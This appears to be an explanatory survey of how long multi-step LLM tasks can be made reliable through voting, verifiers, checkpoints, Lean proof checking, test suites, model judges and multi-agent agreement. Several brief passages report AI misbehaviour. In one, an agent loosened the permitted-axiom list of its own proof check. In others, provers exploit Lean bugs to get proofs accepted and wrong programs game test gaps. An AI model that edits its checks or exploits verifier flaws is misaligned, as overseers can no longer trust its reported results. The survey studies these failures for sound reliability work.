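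These answers are reasonable but don't settle whether the puzzle is too regular. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they were able to treat errors as independent across steps because the steps were so uniform, and that a single step with an unusually high error rate can make a chain fail. When steps are less alike, they suggest rewording the prompt between samples or using different models. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary from the lab where most of the team worked, describes the result as flawless execution of a known plan and names planning as the next thing to work on.

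The original paper includes a small trial in that direction. gpt-4.1-mini had to divide a multiplication problem into two simpler ones, say how to combine their results, and repeat this until the parts were easy enough to solve. Other calls to the same model voted on which division and which combined result to accept. As the number of votes increased, accuracy reached 100% for multiplying two five-digit numbers and 95% for two six-digit numbers. This is a real extension because model calls chose the steps instead of receiving them, and also judged the candidates. But multiplication has standard methods that a model has probably seen many times, and its answers are as easy to compare as Hanoi moves.

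Patel and colleagues extend the approach to business tasks such as processing financial documents. In their system, a planning module divides the task, several models carry out each part, and the voter groups answers with similar meanings. Patel and colleagues report that the system is 14,700 times as reliable as a single agent. The underlying theory requires that errors are independent and that each part of the task has one correct output that someone can check objectively. For parts with such an output, the method is close to MAKER's. The theory's implications are less clear for summarising a contract, where good summaries can differ and similar ones can leave out the same important point.

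A vote on each step also offers no protection if the steps themselves are wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents worked together on open-ended tasks. The first fault typically occurred 18% of the way through a run, and most faults were wrong decisions or invented facts. In 56 runs the fault was in a plan or policy, so going back to an earlier state would have repeated it. With votes on the later steps, the agents would have carried out the same bad plan more accurately. The sample contains only failures, and a language model did the classification, so the numbers don't show how often plans fail in general. They suggest, however, that faults in open-ended work often arise in decisions that MAKER's designers made in advance.

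### When one call is enough

Newer models can complete in one call many chains that once had to be divided into steps. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on 70 chains, each made of 16 mathematics problems in which one answer fed into the next. It got the final answer right on 65 chains when given the whole chain in one call, and on all 70 when each problem had a separate call and a model checked each answer. Dividing a chain of this length therefore brings at most a modest gain, and the difference could be due to chance. The single call also used less than half as many input tokens.

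In 2025, models still differed widely in how many steps they could complete in one reply. On the running-total task described earlier, Sinha and colleagues measured 2,176 steps for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A ten-disk Hanoi puzzle takes 1,023 moves, though a move is not directly comparable with an addition.

Language models still have difficulty with longer puzzles. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle, among them the Towers of Hanoi. They found that accuracy was high on small puzzles but often fell abruptly beyond a certain size, which they interpret as a sign that the models rely on brittle shortcuts instead of following a procedure.

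For the Towers of Hanoi, that inference is doubtful, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle, would solve 8 disks 77% of the time, 10 disks 36% and 12 disks less than 2%. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports the simpler explanation. In its experiment, models had to list the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle with shuffled disk labels, so that they could not recite a memorised solution. Accuracy fell as the list got longer, in a way consistent with small random errors accumulating.

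A single reply cannot list all the moves of the 20-disk puzzle, because current context lengths of about a million tokens leave roughly one token per move. But a model with tools can write a short program to produce the list, which takes much less computation than three million model calls. MAKER's method is therefore most useful for long tasks in which each step needs a language model.

Many practical tasks are of that kind, and newer models still become less reliable as the tasks get longer. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) reports tests on command-line tasks with up to six segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed a typical segment 88% of the time and all six 47% of the time, while the rates for GLM-5.3-Flash were 74% and 16%. Both six-segment rates are close to the sixth power of the single-segment rate. If a program could compare the segments' answers, and if the errors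 varied between attempts, a vote after each segment could raise these rates considerably. But two correct attempts at such a task can leave different files and settings behind, so exact matching would not count them as agreeing.

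## Checking answers when the checker can also be wrong

A *verifier* is a program, test suite or model that accepts or rejects a candidate answer. It checks each answer without comparing it to the others, so two attempts that produce different files can both pass the same tests.

A verifier can also pick out a right answer that is rare among the samples. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example with 128 mathematics problems and up to 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. A majority vote was right on about 43% of the problems, but at least one sample was right on 98% of them, so a perfect verifier would have found a right answer to 98%.

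Real verifiers accept some wrong answers, and this matters most when right answers are rare. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 45 right answers and 95 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only 32% of the time. Iyengar proves that more attempts cannot raise the success rate above this share. If the verifier accepted only 1% of wrong answers, the limit would be 83%.

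### The law for repeated attempts

Zhao and colleagues calculate what happens when a system keeps calling a model until an answer passes t checks. Let ε be the model's error rate, p_a the chance that a check accepts a wrong answer (a false acceptance), and p_r the chance that it rejects a right one (a false rejection). If the checks err independently, an attempt gives a right answer that passes them all with probability (1 − ε)(1 − p_r)ᵗ, and a wrong answer that passes them all with probability εp_aᵗ. Dividing the second by the first gives the odds that an accepted answer is wrong:

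(ε/(1 − ε)) × (p_a/(1 − p_r))ᵗ

Suppose the model is wrong 20% of the time, and each check errs 10% of the time in either direction. The odds that an answer is wrong start at 1 to 4, and each independent check that approves the answer divides them by nine.

| Checks per answer | Odds of an error | Error rate | Model calls per accepted answer | Error rate if the checks always agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
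| 0 | 1 to 4 | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 1 to 36 | 2.7% | 1.35 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 1 to 324 | 0.31% | 1.54 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 1 to 2,916 | 0.034% | 1.71 | 2.7% |

If the checks always agree, the second and third accept whatever the first accepted, so they add computation without removing any errors. A chain of 100 steps succeeds 97% of the time with three independent checks per step, but 6% of the time with three checks that always agree.

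Most real checks probably lie between these extremes. Zhao and colleagues also give a version of the law in which some answers are more deceptive than others. Suppose each check accepts 10% of wrong answers, but 5% of wrong answers pass every check and the other false acceptances are independent. The error rate among accepted answers is then 2.7% after one check, 1.6% after two and 1.7% after three. It rises at the third check because the deceptive answers always pass, while every check rejects another tenth of the right ones. After ten checks it is 3.5%, higher than after one.

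*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) derives the same law in a more general form and compares checking with voting. A check improves the odds that an accepted answer is right whenever it is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, even if the model is rarely right. A vote between two options helps only if the model is right more than half the time. If a model is right only 1% of the time, an answer that passes three independent checks like those in the table is right 88% of the time, and getting one such answer takes about 121 model calls.

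### Redoing a rejected segment

A system can also let the model take several steps before each check. If the check fails, the system returns to the last accepted state, or *checkpoint*, and repeats the segment. With n steps in the chain, k steps per segment and a perfect check that costs as much as c model calls, the expected cost is

(n/k)(k + c)(1 − ε)^(−k)

Suppose a computation of n steps is checked after every k steps, and any segment that fails its check is run again. If each step goes wrong independently with probability ε and a check takes as much work as c steps, then there are n/k segments, each attempt takes k + c steps of work, and an attempt succeeds with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ. Shorter segments require more checks, but longer ones lose more work after an error. When errors are rare and checks take little work, the best interval is close to √(c/ε) steps.

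Zhao and colleagues tested this on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 calculations. At each step the model multiplied a number by a constant, added another constant and kept the last 16 digits. The error rate was 4.9% per step, so about 45% of unchecked chains should have been right, and 51 out of 100 were. Each check took the equivalent of 0.874 model calls, which makes the best interval between checks 3.8 steps. When the researchers checked after every fourth step and repeated each rejected segment, only 1 chain in 100 failed. This took the equivalent of 25.2 model calls per chain on average, as predicted. In a smaller test, voting over 15 samples at every step got all six chains right, but that takes 240 calls per chain.

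The segment check depended on an ordinary program that combined the formulas for each segment's steps into a single formula. That program could have calculated the whole chain, so the experiment is good evidence about how often to check, but not about whether a model can check its own work.

The law also assumes that a repeated segment has a fresh chance of success, but GPT-6 Astra's error rate varied sharply between states. A model that almost always fails from a particular state will probably fail again when it returns there. As a verifier, GPT-6 Astra also accepted natural mistakes and deliberately planted ones at different rates, so a test with planted mistakes may give the wrong value for p_a.

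Going back to an earlier state is harder in open-ended work. In the 95 failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues examined, restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35. One agent, asked to get information from a colleague, renamed its own account to that colleague's name, sent its question to someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account name back.

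Some of the other failures might have been easy to detect. In 72% of the runs, evidence in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend using separate judges to read this unused evidence.

### Proof checkers

The most trustworthy verifiers check formal proofs. In the language Lean, a person or a model writes a proof as computer code, and a small program called the *kernel* checks every step against fixed logical rules. According to *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026), the kernel has about 5,000 lines of code, while the software for constructing proofs has millions. An error in that software can produce a bad proof, but the kernel should reject it. Designers of redundant hardware keep voters simple for the same reason.

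Even so, people found several ways to fool Lean in 2026, often with help from AI. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin and GPT-5.6 Sol found a kernel bug in July that let a malicious program get any statement accepted. Days later, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers, which relied on a different kernel bug. A fix came an hour after the bug report, according to the developers' account, which the forum user skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) lists three more flaws that OpenAI reported after using AI to attack Lean.

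The Collatz bug also shows a limit of using two proof checkers. A separate checker called nanoda did not have that bug, but it had an unrelated one, and Kumar demonstrated that a single proof could exploit both, as the Lean project acknowledges. Two checkers with different bugs would rarely both accept a proof containing an honest mistake, but an attacker who knows both bugs can reliably write a false proof that both accept.

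Flaws can also lie outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a nonsensical proof that appeared to pass because of an error in how Lean splits up text. Bugs can be exploited even without an attacker, because a model rewarded for accepted proofs may learn to use them. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found that at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on a bug in older versions of Lean.

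Developers fixed these bugs, and an ordinary mistake in a proof is very unlikely to get past Lean. A mismatch between the formal statement and the intended one is harder to rule out. As *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) explains, a successful check establishes the statement as someone encoded it, given the definitions and axioms. If the encoding is wrong, the proof can be valid without proving the intended statement.

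The proof's author must also be unable to change the check. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a large project in which AI agents wrote Lean proofs, and an automatic check confirmed that the main theorems did not depend on unfinished proofs or extra axioms. An agent once loosened the list of permitted axioms, and an audit detected the change 14 minutes later.

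### Test suites

Most programs have no formal proof of correctness, so developers run them on test inputs. A test suite can only catch mistakes that affect the program's output on the inputs it contains. In 2024, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan showed that this limits what a language model can achieve through repeated attempts, and that the best number of attempts is often small.

Suppose a model cannot solve a problem, but 5% of its wrong programs pass the tests. After 50 attempts, there is a 92% chance that at least one wrong program has passed. The extra attempts only increase the chance of finding a gap in the tests. This is especially harmful when submitting a wrong program is worse than submitting none.

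Stroebl and colleagues also found that wrong programs from better models are more likely to pass. Iyengar repeated this analysis with 17 models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, using a more thorough test suite to decide which programs were correct. Vicuna-7B's wrong programs passed the basic tests 1.5% of the time, while GPT-4o's passed 31% of the time. This is probably because a strong model's mistakes affect only unusual inputs, which the basic tests leave out.

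A strong model can still give better final results. Suppose the tests accept every correct program, and the strong model writes a correct program 90% of the time and the weak one 10%. With those rates of false acceptance, an accepted program from the strong model is wrong 3.3% of the time, against 11.9% for the weak one. But passing the tests multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 67 for the weak model and by only about 3 for the strong one. An engineer who switches to a better model therefore has to measure the test suite's false acceptance rate again.

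### Models as judges

When there are no suitable tests, people often ask another model to judge the answer. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight model judges on 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems from MATH-500. A third of these answers were accepted by at least six of the judges. A single call to a randomly chosen judge accepted wrong answers 50.7% of the time, and a majority vote of nine calls accepted them 53.4% of the time. The majority vote also raised acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, so the extra calls made almost no difference to the final results.

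More calls did help on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A majority vote of nine calls accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single call and raised the final success rate by 4.8 points when the judges had 64 candidates to choose from. Whether more judging is worthwhile therefore depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes, which a small test with known answers can reveal.

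False rejections matter more when there is no second attempt. On a set of software repairs, a coding agent's single attempt succeeded 32.5% of the time. When a model judge had to approve the repair first, the success rate fell to 25.1% because the judge rejected some good repairs.

Models' errors overlap when they judge answers, as Kim and colleagues found in 2025 when models answered ordinary test questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so by the formula for effective votes the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for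 the best single judge. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

The task makes judges look somewhat worse than they are, because people disagree about many of these sentences and a minority answer may be defensible. But the correlation was about as high when the judges had to pick the better of two chatbot responses.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on a similar choice between two responses:

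| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models came from different companies, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. With independent errors, a majority vote would have been wrong about 2% of the time instead of 6.7%. Adding the five small models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised its majority accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% of the three leading models in the table. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3%. So an engineer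 choosing judges should measure the accuracy of the whole panel, because neither independence nor individual accuracy is enough to predict it.

A judge may also make the same mistake as the model that wrote the answer. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an economist's account of using AI agents to develop proofs, warns that a flawed lemma would pass if both the proposing model and the checking model accepted it. Further checks by the same judge are least useful in this case, and a numerical test or a formal proof would be a better second check.

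### When two free-text answers count as the same

Simple rules for matching written answers can be too strict. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that one standard program for scoring arithmetic problems looks for the words "The answer is" followed by a number, so it marks many right answers wrong because of their wording.

Counting different wordings of one answer as separate answers can change the result of a vote. Suppose 20% of samples give the right answer in one wording, 20% give it in another, and 30% all give one wrong answer in the same words. The right answer should win with 40%, but a voter that compares exact words picks the wrong one.

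A model can group answers by meaning instead, but it may then treat different answers as the same. Two summaries of a lease may look alike although one gives the tenant 30 days to leave and the other 60. A model may also match A with B and B with C but not A with C, so that the winner depends on the order of comparison. Unlike the simple program that counted the votes in MAKER, this voter contains a component that can fail. It is safer to ask for the decisive facts in a fixed format, such as a date or a sum of money, and compare those with ordinary code.

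### Groups of agents that must agree

Some systems have no central voter, so the agents must agree on an answer by exchanging messages. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer tested this in *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) with groups of 4, 8 or 16 copies of a small Qwen3 model. Each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50. In every round, each agent proposed a number, gave a reason and voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if all the agents agreed on any one of the starting numbers within 50 rounds.

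Even with no faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The rate was 67.4% for the 14-billion-parameter model and 15.8% for the 8-billion-parameter one, and larger groups succeeded less often. Warning the larger model that some agents might be malicious reduced its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

The experimenters then added between one and four agents told to disrupt the group. The honest agents succeeded less often, mostly because they ran out of time, and they rarely settled on an invalid number. The faulty agents had to send the same message to everyone, so the problem was easier than the Byzantine faults that engineers have to handle in aircraft computers.

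A group can also agree on a wrong answer. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) therefore treats weak models as the faulty members and measures how the agents' accuracy changes over six rounds of messages. Accuracy is a more useful measure than agreement when the question has a right answer, since a weak model may persuade a strong one to abandon that answer.

Berdoz and colleagues used only two small models and one strategy for the faulty agents, so stronger models may well do better. But without faulty agents, ordinary programs could solve the number game in one round by all adopting the lowest proposal. Designers can let models produce the proposals and leave the agreement to a fixed protocol that has been proven correct.
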